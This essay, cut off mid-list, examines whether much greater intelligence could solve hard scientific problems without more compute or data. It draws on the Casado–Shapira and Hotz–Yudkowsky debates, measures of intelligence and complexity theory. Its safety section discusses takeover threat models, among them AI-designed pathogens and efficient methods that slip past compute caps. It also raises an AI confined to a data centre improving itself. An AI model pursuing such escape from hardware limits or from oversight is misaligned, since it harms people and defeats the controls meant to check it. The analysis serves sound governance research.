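# Would far greater intelligence solve hard scientific problems if computing power and data stayed the same?

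## What is the disagreement, and who holds which view?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a much more intelligent system could solve hard scientific problems, such as designing a drug or forecasting a turbulent flow, without more computing power or new data. Some expect that it could, because they think today's scientists and programs make poor use of the computers and data they already have. Others think the lack of computing power and data is the obstacle, so a more intelligent system would soon get stuck at the same point as everyone else.

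Compute is the number of elementary operations, such as additions and comparisons, that a computer performs to train an AI system, run it or run its experiments. Data are the recorded observations a reasoner can use, and holding data fixed means allowing no new measurements. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting from an input to an answer. Intelligence here means how well a system turns a given amount of compute and data into solutions, though researchers have proposed rival measures. A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Saudi Gazette's *The Future of superintelligence Is far from Clear, says futurist* (2018), the philosopher Nick Bostrom has also used a looser definition that includes any system radically smarter than the average human brain.

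Much of the dispute is about how far hard scientific problems have an order that a better method can use, as a dictionary does. A reader who checks a dictionary's 100,000 entries one by one from the start will look at about 50,000 of them on average to find a word. A reader who opens the book in the middle, sees which half must contain the word, and repeats this on that half needs at most 17 looks. The second reader is faster with the same eyes and the same book, but only because the entries are in alphabetical order. If they were shuffled, the reader would have to check them one by one.

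The futurist Ian Pearson told a CNBC panel in Dubai in February 2018 that AI could be "billions of times smarter than humans" (Kharpal, *AI will be ‘billions of times’ smarter than humans*). Such a figure means little unless we know what it measures. Two exchanges from 2023 and 2024 are more useful because the people in them gave reasons.

### Casado and Shapira

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, previously worked on simulation in the nuclear weapons programme at Livermore. In a 2024 discussion of AI's prospects with the podcast host Nathan Labenz, in Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, he said that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe."

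The reasoning behind the slogan starts from nonlinear systems, in which effects are not proportional to causes and a small disturbance can grow into a large one. Casado argued that even someone who knows every rule of such a system still has to compute what it will do, and that there is not enough hardware, material or energy to do so for long. His example was the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, the churning that follows when a dense fluid lies on top of a lighter one and something disturbs the boundary. He said that after 30 years of work, researchers know roughly what the churning will look like but cannot predict the specifics.

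He saw no reason why AI should be exempt from this. Giving a computer exact instructions takes the least computation. Describing only the desired end state and leaving the machine to work out the steps takes more. Giving it a pile of data and asking it to find patterns takes even more, and this is how AI systems work. On this account, a trained model may discover rules that nobody had written down, but working out what follows from them still takes computation.

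Casado's second argument was about data. He described the universe as "heavy-tailed", meaning that most of the distinct situations a system meets are rare. He imagined a helpdesk chatbot that answers 90% of requests, but 85% of all requests are password resets, and people must still handle half of the distinct kinds of problem. Past data covers common cases well but unusual ones badly, and new science consists largely of unusual cases.

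Labenz objected that nobody needs to simulate the universe. He argued that people look at their surroundings, consider their goals and choose a next step, and that a machine that chose better steps would be powerful without predicting anything irreducibly complex. Casado replied that any action in the physical world requires a simulation of that world.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks AI may well cause human extinction, answered Casado by playing clips of this conversation and responding to each. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, he describes intelligence as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in exponentially large search spaces. A search space is the set of all candidate answers, and it is exponentially large when each added element multiplies the number of candidates. The possible essays of a given length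 are an example. Shapira put the size of such a space at 10 to the power of a million. A trillion sample essays would be a negligible fraction of it, yet a language model finds an acceptable essay in seconds. The model cannot be trying the candidates one by one, so it must be exploiting some pattern in how good essays are made.

Shapira made the same point about the board game Go. Casado had written that more compute could search such a game exhaustively, though programs that win at Go don't do this. Shapira asked whether Casado meant more compute than anyone could ever build, since with that much, exhaustive search would work on almost any problem whose solutions people can recognise.

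Shapira agreed that finite resources cannot model arbitrary chaos. He also accepted that a superintelligence could not break every cipher or solve every instance of certain puzzles that are easy to state but, as far as anyone knows, very slow to solve. But he denied that chaos mattered much, because one can "wall off" the parts of the world that nobody can predict and work with the rest. He cannot predict where any air molecule in his house will go, but he can still walk to the kitchen. In his account, understanding means having a compact model of the parts that matter, which takes much less computation than simulating what they are made of.

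Casado and Shapira disagree less than their tone suggests. Casado said he fully expected AI models to learn the interactions of genes and proteins inside cells from raw measurements, but he regarded this as the next step in 80 years of simulation. He also said he would change his mind if a model could simulate a nonlinear system for longer than conventional methods can. That would test forecasting, though, and Shapira's claim is mostly about design. Someone who wants to mix two fluids doesn't need to know where each swirl ends up, and a rough idea of the churning, which Casado grants is possible, may be enough.

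Shapira's case is also incomplete. People's ability to engineer things proves that useful shortcuts exist, but not how many large ones remain undiscovered. Engineers also found the known shortcuts by building things and watching them fail, not by thought alone. Labenz's forecast about cells, on which Shapira leaned heavily, relied on many new kinds of biological data and on laboratory tests of the model's suggestions, so it would not settle what intelligence can do with data held fixed.

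Shapira came closest to that cleaner comparison when he said that the same trillion examples would have been useless to the best algorithms of five years earlier. His comparison keeps the data fixed, but not the computing power. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, dates from 2017, and developers spent much of 2019 to 2024 training larger versions of it on more hardware.

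### Hotz and Yudkowsky

In August 2023, the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Hotz accepted that an AI might improve itself, but denied that intelligence could "go critical" inside a server farm and then wipe out humanity with diamond nanobots, hypothetical machines the size of large molecules. He called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that a large enough gap in ability between machines and people would be dangerous, however long it took to develop.

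Hotz posted his own account the next day under his online name, geohot, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. "Search and optimization are not magic, they are just hard", he wrote. He drew a comparison with AES, a standard cipher whose shortest keys have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Everyone accepts that a superintelligence could not guess such a key, and Hotz thought people should accept that many other searches, including designing a nanobot that works at the first attempt, will stay very hard too.

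The comparison between AES and chemistry is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Cryptographers built AES so that an attacker learns nothing from a near miss, but a chemist can often learn something about what to try next from a molecule that almost works. Yudkowsky did not show that searching for a nanobot design would be easy, either. When Hotz called the problem hard, Yudkowsky kept asking why, Hotz kept answering that it could not be done, and they moved on.

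Hotz and Yudkowsky had a better example in chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large crowd of people who voted on each move over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, with any amount of practice, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop, so this is a real case of a better method defeating far more brainpower. It is also a favourable case, because the rules of chess are completely known and players don't need to run experiments to discover them.

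The disagreement about crowds carried over to Hotz's forecast. Hotz wrote in his post that all the world's machines together have 2 zettaflops of compute (a zettaflop is 10^21 operations a second) and all the world's people have 160,000. People therefore have 80,000 times as much, a gap of about 16 doublings. He assumed one doubling every four years, so the machines would need about 64 years to catch up, and he concluded that their rise would be slow and predictable. Yudkowsky accepted during the debate that humanity has more compute in total, but he called the comparison misleading because people combine their thinking so badly. The comparison also assumes that strength can be measured in operations per second, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks a better algorithm can do the same work with a thousandth of the operations has no reason to accept that measure.

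Hotz thinks the brain runs close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, while Yudkowsky put it about a million times above that. Even if Hotz is right, the limit applies to the energy each operation uses, not to how many operations a good idea requires.

About fifteen minutes in, Hotz agreed that intelligences "billions of times smarter than humanity" would mean trouble, but he questioned whether anything could become that intelligent, and how fast.

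### The two positions at their strongest

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the debaters never isolated what they disagreed about. The same could be said of Casado and Shapira, and neither pair considered the case where compute and data are both fixed. The positions below are therefore reconstructions that tidy up what the four men said and apply it to that case.

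The case that far greater intelligence would be enough:

1. The answer to a hard problem sits among an astronomical number of candidates, but the world is orderly, and a method that exploits the order can skip nearly all of them.
2. Human scientists and present programs have found only a small part of that order, so the best possible methods are far better than the best known ones.
3. Most goals do not require anyone to predict chaotic systems in detail, because an engineer can choose designs that behave predictably.
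4. Success in a contest takes no perfect answers, only answers well ahead of everyone else's.

If all four hold, a superintelligence confined to today's computers and today's records would still solve many problems that now look stuck.

The case that compute and data are the real limits:

1. Many open problems concern systems with a great many interacting parts, and for these nobody knows a method much cheaper than working through the steps.
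2. The number of steps soon exceeds what any existing machine can perform, however well the reasoner understands the rules.
3. The rules themselves come largely from measurement. Casado pointed out that simulations of an exploding car, or of an airplane hitting a building, depend on tables of material properties that people obtained by testing the materials.
4. Skill at problems where the records are rich, or the rules fully known, does not carry over to problems where they are not.

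If these hold, extra intelligence on the same hardware and data would bring some improvements and then stop.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much undiscovered order there is, and both offer only indirect evidence. Thirty years without a formula for churning fluids is some evidence that none exists, but researchers also spent fifty years without a good method for protein folding before one was found. Past shortcuts don't guarantee that there will be another. One answer also seems unlikely to fit every problem. Shapira accepts that some searches are hopeless for any mind, and Casado accepts that learned models will succeed in some sciences, so they now disagree largely about which problems are tractable and whether those include the most important ones.

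### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

The people in these exchanges care about the question mainly because of its implications for safety. Many proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe rely on limiting hardware, because governments can count advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. In the debate with Hotz, Yudkowsky confirmed that he would ask for international control over AI chips, though both men found the idea of such an authority terrifying.

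A limit on computing power restricts what an AI can do only to the extent that its ability depends on compute. Suppose a treaty caps the number of operations anyone may use to train a system, and researchers then find a method that gets the same result with a hundredth as many. A developer who obeys the cap could now build a system that would previously have taken a hundred times the permitted amount. Inspectors would also find it much harder to detect such a method than a warehouse of chips. Shapira described the extreme case, in which a hacker in a basement takes a freely available model that is already close to superintelligence and makes it superintelligent.

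If Casado and Hotz are right, hardware limits would work much better than in the scenario Yudkowsky and Shapira fear. They would also be less urgent, because no system could advance faster than its supply of chips and experiments allowed. Casado opposed compute limits because he saw them as an unprecedented restriction on a basic tool of computer science. Hotz was worried about ownership, and did not want any single organisation to acquire 51% of the world's compute.

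If a dangerous project, such as designing a new pathogen, needs data from repeated laboratory work, people at the laboratories and their suppliers can notice and intervene even after limits on chips have failed. But if a sufficiently intelligent system could get the design right from published records alone, the only laboratory work left would be making the pathogen, and there would be far fewer chances to catch the project.

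## What could "a billion times more intelligent" mean on the same hardware?

Neither Pearson nor Hotz gave a unit when they spoke of machines billions of times smarter than people. Depending on the unit, a billion-fold increase on the same hardware may be meaningless, impossible, trivial or enormous.

### IQ and thinking speed

An IQ score is a place in a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, just as a runner who comes fifth is not twice as fast as one who comes tenth. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about one person in a billion scores above 190. With about eight billion people alive, there is nobody left to rank a few points beyond that, so an IQ of 100 billion, a billion times the average, would not describe anything.

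IQ tests are poorly suited to machines. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagined a program made only of specialized routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which could earn a respectable score and be almost useless at everything else. Psychologists can draw wider conclusions from a person's score because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others.

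Some of the people most worried about superintelligence accept that intelligence has no single scale. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point but adds that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence needs a single scale. But without one, nobody can claim that a system is a particular number of times more intelligent, whether ten or a billion.

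Thinking speed does have a unit. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the same website, the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps billions. The smaller figure comes from comparing transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor steps in a row to match one firing, the machine would be 10,000 times faster. This advantage comes from doing more operations each second, so it disappears when compute is fixed.

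Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Adding minds to a collective takes more compute, but organising the existing ones better does not. Most people have quality in mind when they imagine a cleverer machine on the same computer, and *Superintelligence 5* says it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor."

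### An average over all environments

Legg and Hutter, two computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure that would apply to any system at all. They collected definitions from psychologists and took from them the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a chess opponent or a maze, and it also sends back rewards, numbers that record how well the agent is doing. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

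Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at everything except chess. A crude program that only records which actions were rewarded last time would score higher.

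On this scale, a billion-fold increase over a human is almost certainly impossible. The weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. A machine could be a billion times better than a person only if the person scored no more than one billionth. But anyone who collects the full reward in a single environment with a 29-bit description already scores about one part in 540 million. Twenty-nine bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text, and some very simple environments give full reward whatever the agent does. The exact lengths depend on which basic computer the programs are written for, and Legg and Hutter had no fully satisfactory way to choose one, but only a strange choice would put a person's score below a billionth.

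Despite the low ceiling, people could still be far from the best possible scientists. A particular environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^−1000, so mastering it barely changes the score. A machine that solved many scientific problems this complex might score almost the same as a person. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

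Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating it and said that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward.

A bigger difficulty for the question of fixed hardware is that Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, and that no computer could run. They called adding resources to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

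That seems right about the everyday word, but the rat would still be a remarkable discovery for anyone short of hardware. A human brain is several hundred times the size of a rat's and could presumably do far more with the same method. Legg and Hutter called the rat's advantage "efficiency of intelligence" and said that finding it was a key goal of AI research. Their score already counts one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting rewards sooner.

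### Counting bits of search

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on how small a target a system hits. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and the target's size is the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. This fraction is also the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. The score in bits is how many times one would have to halve the full list to reach that fraction. A one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion target about 40.

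A billion is about 2^30, so hitting a target a billion times smaller adds 30 bits of optimisation, which is only about eight characters of sensible English. Choosing at random among 26 letters and a space takes about 4.75 bits per character. Legg and Hutter report that people, using their knowledge of language and the world, can predict English well enough to need only about 1 bit per character. Each character of sensible English therefore represents about 3.75 bits of optimisation compared with random typing, so a person who writes nine words instead of seven has improved on this measure by more than a factor of a billion.

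The measure covers only the outcome. One reader objected under Yudkowsky's post that it doesn't account for the number of trials. A machine that tries every possibility and keeps the best gets the highest available score, however stupidly it works. The score also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such proposals, includes this default in its general set-up. Scores would be far lower if the default were a competent human's first attempt rather than random typing.

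Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and did not mean these bits to measure it by themselves. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he divides optimisation power by the resources a system needs, or by the optimisation that others had already put into it.

Dividing bits by trials gives strange results, however. Suppose a program picks designs at random and keeps the best. With 2^20 trials it will typically reach about 20 bits. On a computer a million times larger, it can run about 2^40 trials and will typically reach about 40 bits. Bits per trial have fallen by a factor of about 500,000, even though the program is the same.

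A better way to compare two methods is to fix the result and count the operations each needs to reach it. The ratio of these counts, called algorithmic efficiency, gives "a billion times" a definite meaning. If one method finds a working design in 10^18 operations and another finds an equally good one in 10^9, the second is a billion times more efficient at that task, but it may be no better at another. Someone who claims a machine is a billion times more intelligent in this sense should therefore say which tasks the claim covers.

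### Storrs Hall's upper limit

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in a post for the Foresight Institute that this kind of efficiency must have an upper limit. He measures it by dividing IQ, which he takes "as including speed", by operations per second. The result is meant to show how much intelligence a program gets from each operation.

Storrs Hall adapts John Searle's Chinese Room to argue that the ratio cannot grow forever. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who does not understand Chinese answers questions in it by following written instructions. In Storrs Hall's version, the instructions are an AI program, which the man runs by flipping cards. The room is probably a quadrillion (10^15) times too slow to compete with a person. The program can rewrite itself, and the man can have as many extra cards and files as he likes, but he cannot flip them any faster. If better programs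 could raise the ratio without limit, the room would eventually think in real time, or faster. Storrs Hall considers that clearly impossible, so he concludes that the ratio has a limit. He adds that computer scientists have provably optimal algorithms for many problems, and that our instinct is that one exists for every well-defined problem, whether or not anyone can find it.

His conclusion is right if it concerns a single task, and there is a simpler way to reach it. Every answer takes at least one operation, and a long answer takes more because the man has to write it out. Operations come in whole numbers, so every question has a minimum number needed to answer it, and no improvement in method can go below that.

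The argument about the room is weaker. With unlimited cards, the man could keep a prepared answer to every possible question. By repeatedly halving the file, as the dictionary reader does, he could find the right answer among a trillion in about 40 looks, which would take less than a minute at one card a second. The obstacle is that a file covering every conversation would be absurdly large, but Storrs Hall's rules allow it. His instinct about optimal algorithms is also wrong in general. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one on all but a finite number of inputs. Those problems are highly artificial, however, and the simpler argument about a single question still holds.

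Storrs Hall has shown that improvement must stop somewhere, but even on his own numbers, a billion-fold gain could come long before that. If a better program made the card-flipping room a billion times more efficient, the room would still be a million times too slow to keep up with a person, so a gain of that size isn't absurd.

### The same gain from hardware or from a better method

Headroom is the gap between the best known method for a task and the best possible one. The term helps clarify what people disagree about when they argue about intelligence and compute.

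Suppose a new method needs only a billionth as many operations as the old one for a certain task. A computer that can perform C operations in the time available can finish the task with the new method if the old method would have needed no more than a billion times C. A computer with a billion times the computing power could finish it with the old method in exactly the same cases. For that task, a billion-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect as a billion times more hardware.

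Hotz puts the combined computing power of all the world's computers at 2 zettaflops. A billionth of that is 2 teraflops, less than a current gaming graphics card can do. So on any task where a method a billion times more efficient than today's exists, one such card using it could match all the world's computers running today's method.

If a sceptic like Casado thinks hardware is what holds a problem back, he must expect a billion times more of it to help, so he can't say that a method a billion times more efficient would be worth little. He has to argue that no such method exists, or that nobody will find it. Casado does argue this about churning fluids, but that is a claim about how much the methods for one problem can improve, and he would need to make it again for protein design, drug discovery and every other problem. Someone who believes in superintelligence must likewise show that a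 billion-fold better method is possible for the task, as well as valuable.

Some tasks can't be done with a billion times less work. Adding up a million numbers means reading all of them, and the ordinary method does little more than that. The gain from a better method often grows with the size of the problem. The dictionary reader's halving method cuts the work by a factor of about 3,000 for 100,000 entries, but the dictionary would need more than 70 billion entries for the same method to cut it by a factor of a billion. No task that now takes fewer than a billion operations can be improved that much, since even a perfect method has to perform at least one operation.

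Measured past gains show that there was once room for improvement, but they can't directly show how much is left. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that there is little left above the brain, which it considers already reasonably "pareto-efficient", meaning that one could not improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A reader replied that if animal brains are efficient in the same way, then efficiency didn't stop humans from becoming far more intelligent than chimpanzees. If they aren't, somebody needs to explain why human brains are different. The reply makes the brain's efficiency a poor reason to rule out large improvements, though it doesn't establish that they are possible.

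The comparison between methods and hardware has practical exceptions. If each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before it, a method with a billionth of the steps can speed it up, but a billion computers can't. However, a method that saves operations by storing huge tables may not fit on the same computer.

Neither helps when the problem is missing information. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. Neither a cleverer player nor one with a larger computer can do better without some way of seeing how the coins will land. So someone who thinks science is short of measurements can accept everything above about hardware and headroom and still expect a superintelligence with today's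 data to get stuck.

### What thirty bits buys

Suppose a laboratory wants a molecule with a certain property and has a computer program that can check whether a proposed design works. Each design comes from a series of yes-or-no choices, so each extra choice doubles the number of possible designs. The program checks designs one after another, at a billion a second. In 13 days it can check all 2^50 designs with 50 choices, or about a quadrillion, but it can't get through all the designs with many more choices than that.

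Now a more intelligent system finds a way to rule out all but one in a billion designs without testing them. This is a gain of 30 bits of search, where each bit halves the number of designs that must be tested. The table shows how long a full search would take before and after this gain on the same computer, ignoring the short time needed to rule designs out.

| Designs to search | Old method | Method with 30 bits of gain |
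|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 13 days | 0.001 seconds |
| 2^60 | 37 years | 1 second |
| 2^80 | 38 million years | 13 days |
| 2^100 | 40 trillion years | 37,000 years |

The gain cuts the search of 2^60 designs from the work of a career to a second. The search of 2^100 designs also becomes a billion times faster, but it still takes longer than the laboratory can wait. Finishing it in 13 days would take another 20 bits, or a further million-fold gain. The billion-fold gain raises the largest manageable design from 50 choices to 80, which greatly helps a chemist whose problem has 70 choices but doesn't help one whose problem has 100.

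So a billionfold improvement can be enormous and still not make every search possible. The example is also harder than many real problems because it assumes that the laboratory needs to check every design. If about a million of the 2^100 designs are good enough, a search in random order would find one after about 2^80 candidates on average, and the 30-bit method could check that many in 13 days. Shapira's confidence that intelligence can find valuable targets depends partly on there being many acceptable answers.

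The problem may also have more structure. If the program could judge each of the 100 choices separately, it would need at most 200 tests, and the gain would be about 92 bits instead of 30. If the problem has no structure, the gain is zero bits and nobody can do better than go through the list. AES encryption is designed so that guessing a key is this kind of problem.

### Which computing has to stay the same?

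People who compare systems "on the same hardware" may hold different things fixed. They may fix only the operations a system uses while it works on a problem, or they may also fix the operations used to train it. They may even include everything researchers used to find the method, counting the experiments that failed.

Suppose a model uses 10^15 operations to answer a question, and its developers train a replacement with a thousand times as much computing. The replacement gives better answers with the same number of operations per question. It counts as a more intelligent system on the same hardware if only the computing used to answer questions is held fixed, but if training counts too, the improvement came from using more hardware. The Chinese Room is the extreme case, because its prepared answers make it look very efficient when somebody did all the thinking beforehand.

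Yudkowsky similarly noted that Deep Blue's programmers built it once, while the machine had to search for good moves again in every game. Counting only the work done during a game leaves out the programmers' skill. This is why prior optimisation matters in his second way of dividing. A system that achieves a result with little help from its designers has done more than one that needed years of their work, even if both use the same number of operations when they run.

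The compute used to discover a better design is the easiest to overlook. Imagine that researchers try 1,000 network designs in small training runs, and the best one needs only a tenth of the usual operations to train. Anyone who trains a system with it afterwards gets the full saving, but it may take years for those savings to exceed the compute the researchers used on the 999 failures. Once they publish the design, other developers can use it without repeating the search.

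Which computing to count depends on why someone is asking. An inspector enforcing a cap on training compute has to worry about any efficient method already in circulation, however much computing went into finding it. Someone who wants to know whether an AI confined to one data centre could make itself far more intelligent has to count the computing used in every experiment, because the AI's experiments and its thinking use the same machines.

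Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a similar case, in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing hardware. Its examples include new network architectures, training methods and scaffolding, the programs that let a model use tools or work in stages. Total computation can still grow on existing hardware, since the same chips do twice as much work in two years as in one. Forethought also counts better data as a software improvement. Selecting more carefully from existing records would meet the condition that data stay the same, but adding new measurements would break it.

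Shapira's hacker in a basement uses little computing power himself, but he starts from a freely available model that took a company an enormous number of operations to train. His success would show that the last step took little computing power, but not that intelligence can do without the hardware used for the earlier steps.

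## Does computational complexity limit even the cleverest solver?

In the molecule search above, a billion-fold gain raised the largest manageable design from 50 choices to 80. How much the same gain helps on another problem depends on how quickly the work grows with the problem's size. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies that growth. Some of its theorems hold for every possible method, including undiscovered ones, so people who doubt that a superintelligence could do much often cite it.

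### P, NP and the travelling salesman

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each city on a list once and returns to the start. With N cities there are (N − 1)!/2 possible routes, where (N − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N − 1. Ten cities have 181,440 routes. Twenty-two cities have about 2.6 × 10^19, which would take a computer about 800 years to check at a billion routes a second.

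In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that avoids checking every route one by one. The best way to finish the journey depends only on where the salesman is and which cities he still has to visit, not on the order in which he visited the others. A program can therefore work out the best finish once for each such situation and reuse it. This takes roughly N^2 × 2^N steps for N cities. For 22 cities that is 2 billion steps, or about two seconds. But each extra city still more than doubles the work, and 60 cities would take the same computer about 130,000 years.

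Complexity theorists put a problem in the class P if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size N, such as N^2 or N^3. Sorting a list is in P. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which anyone can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly, even if finding the evidence is slow. "Is there a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because someone who has such a route can prove the answer is yes by adding up the distances. Everything in P is also in NP.

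A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. This is possible because problems can be translated into each other. For example, a timetable puzzle can become a list of cities that has a short route only if the timetable works. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every instance of it in N^3 steps would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems in logistics, engineering and logic.

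### What mathematicians have proved

Some problems have no fast method. The time hierarchy theorem, published by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, implies that some problems which a computer can solve in about 2^N steps for an input of size N have no method that takes only N^2, N^7 or any other fixed power of N.

The proof uses this task: given a program whose text is N characters long, run it on its own text for up to 2^N steps and give the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. Following these instructions directly takes a little more than 2^N steps. Suppose a clever program could always do the task in far fewer steps, and give it its own text. It finishes well within the limit, so the correct answer is the opposite of the one it gives, and it fails the task. (If its text is too short for this to work, one can add blank lines until 2^N is large enough.) Greater intelligence can't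 get round the proof, because it applies to every program.

That task is artificial, but Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess is just as hard when extended to boards of any size. The number of steps needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. This doesn't prevent Stockfish from beating every human, because it plays on a board of one size and wins without playing perfectly.

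Nobody has proved anything comparable about the travelling salesman problem. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a method that is fast and exact on every instance, but nobody has proved this in more than fifty years of trying. Even if P equals NP, the practical effect might be small, because a method that takes N^100 steps on a problem of size N counts as fast in this theory, and it would need about 10^30 steps when N is 2.

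### How much larger a problem a billion-fold gain allows

If the work grows as N^k, where N is the problem's size, a billion-fold gain multiplies the largest solvable size by 10^(9/k). If the work doubles with every extra unit of size, as in the molecule search, the same gain adds about 30 units to the largest solvable size.

| How the work grows | Effect of a billion-fold gain | A limit of 100 becomes |
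|---|---|---|
| N | 1 billion times larger | 100 billion |
| N^2 | about 31,600 times larger | 3.2 million |
| N^3 | 1,000 times larger | 100,000 |
| N^7 | about 19 times larger | 1,900 |
| 2^N | 30 more units | 130 |

Adding up a list of numbers belongs in the top row, and comparing every pair of atoms in a molecule belongs in the second. CCSD(T), a method chemists use when they need high accuracy, takes about N^7 steps. Trying every combination of N yes-or-no choices belongs in the last row.

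The table assumes that the gain is the same at every problem size, as it would be with faster hardware. A better method may move the problem to another row, and then the gain grows with the problem's size. With 22 cities, Held and Karp's method takes about 10^10 times fewer steps than checking every route, and with 60 cities it takes about 10^58 times fewer. Complexity theory can rule out such a move only where someone has proved a minimum number of steps, and nobody has done that for most problems that scientists care about.

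### Why hard problems might confine any intelligence

Keith Adams makes the broadest version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, thinks that people argue about superintelligence using a word that has no technical meaning. (Legg and Hutter did give it one, but his argument doesn't depend on this.) Hardness has an exact definition and applies to any solver. He points out that hard problems come up constantly in ordinary life: the travelling salesman problem, packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and finding values that make a logical expression true. He concludes that such problems would constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people. He suggests that if we want stronger constraints, we should deliberately build them out of hard problems, as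 cryptographers do.

Adams acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproven and that he has no exact way to turn cryptography into AI safety. The bigger gap is between his theorems and his examples, since delivery companies plan good routes every day and engineers routinely use programs that solve huge logical expressions. His argument also leaves open how close people have come to the limits that apply to every solver.

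In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam observes that simulating molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. Chemists can't exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave, for more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, and Naam says the work for even the fastest and least accurate of these grows with the square of the problem's size (N^2).

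By that figure, however, a trillion-fold gain lets chemists simulate systems a million times larger, compared with only about 50 times larger using an N^7 method. Chemistry can also seem as hard as ever because chemists used each gain to study larger molecules and get more accurate results.

Naam then applies the same scaling to AI that designs better AI. Suppose a team builds a system twice as intelligent as itself, and the work of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence. A designer twice as capable then produces a system only √2 times as intelligent, so the second system is about 40% more intelligent than the first. The third gains 19% over the second, and the series levels off at twice the first system's intelligence, or four times the team's. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes an earlier version in which the first system could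 only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. He objects that the first system could have copied itself instead. Naam's corrected figures avoid this problem, but they depend on every generation working for the same length of time. If each worked four times as long, the limit would rise to 16 times the team's intelligence. Naam also offers the square only as an analogy, and gives no evidence that designing intelligence scales that way.

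Hotz, posting as geohot, based his comparison on one example, AES. Whether a superintelligence would also fail at other searches depends on how much they resemble the search for an encryption key.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern restates the complexity argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to do belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
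3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
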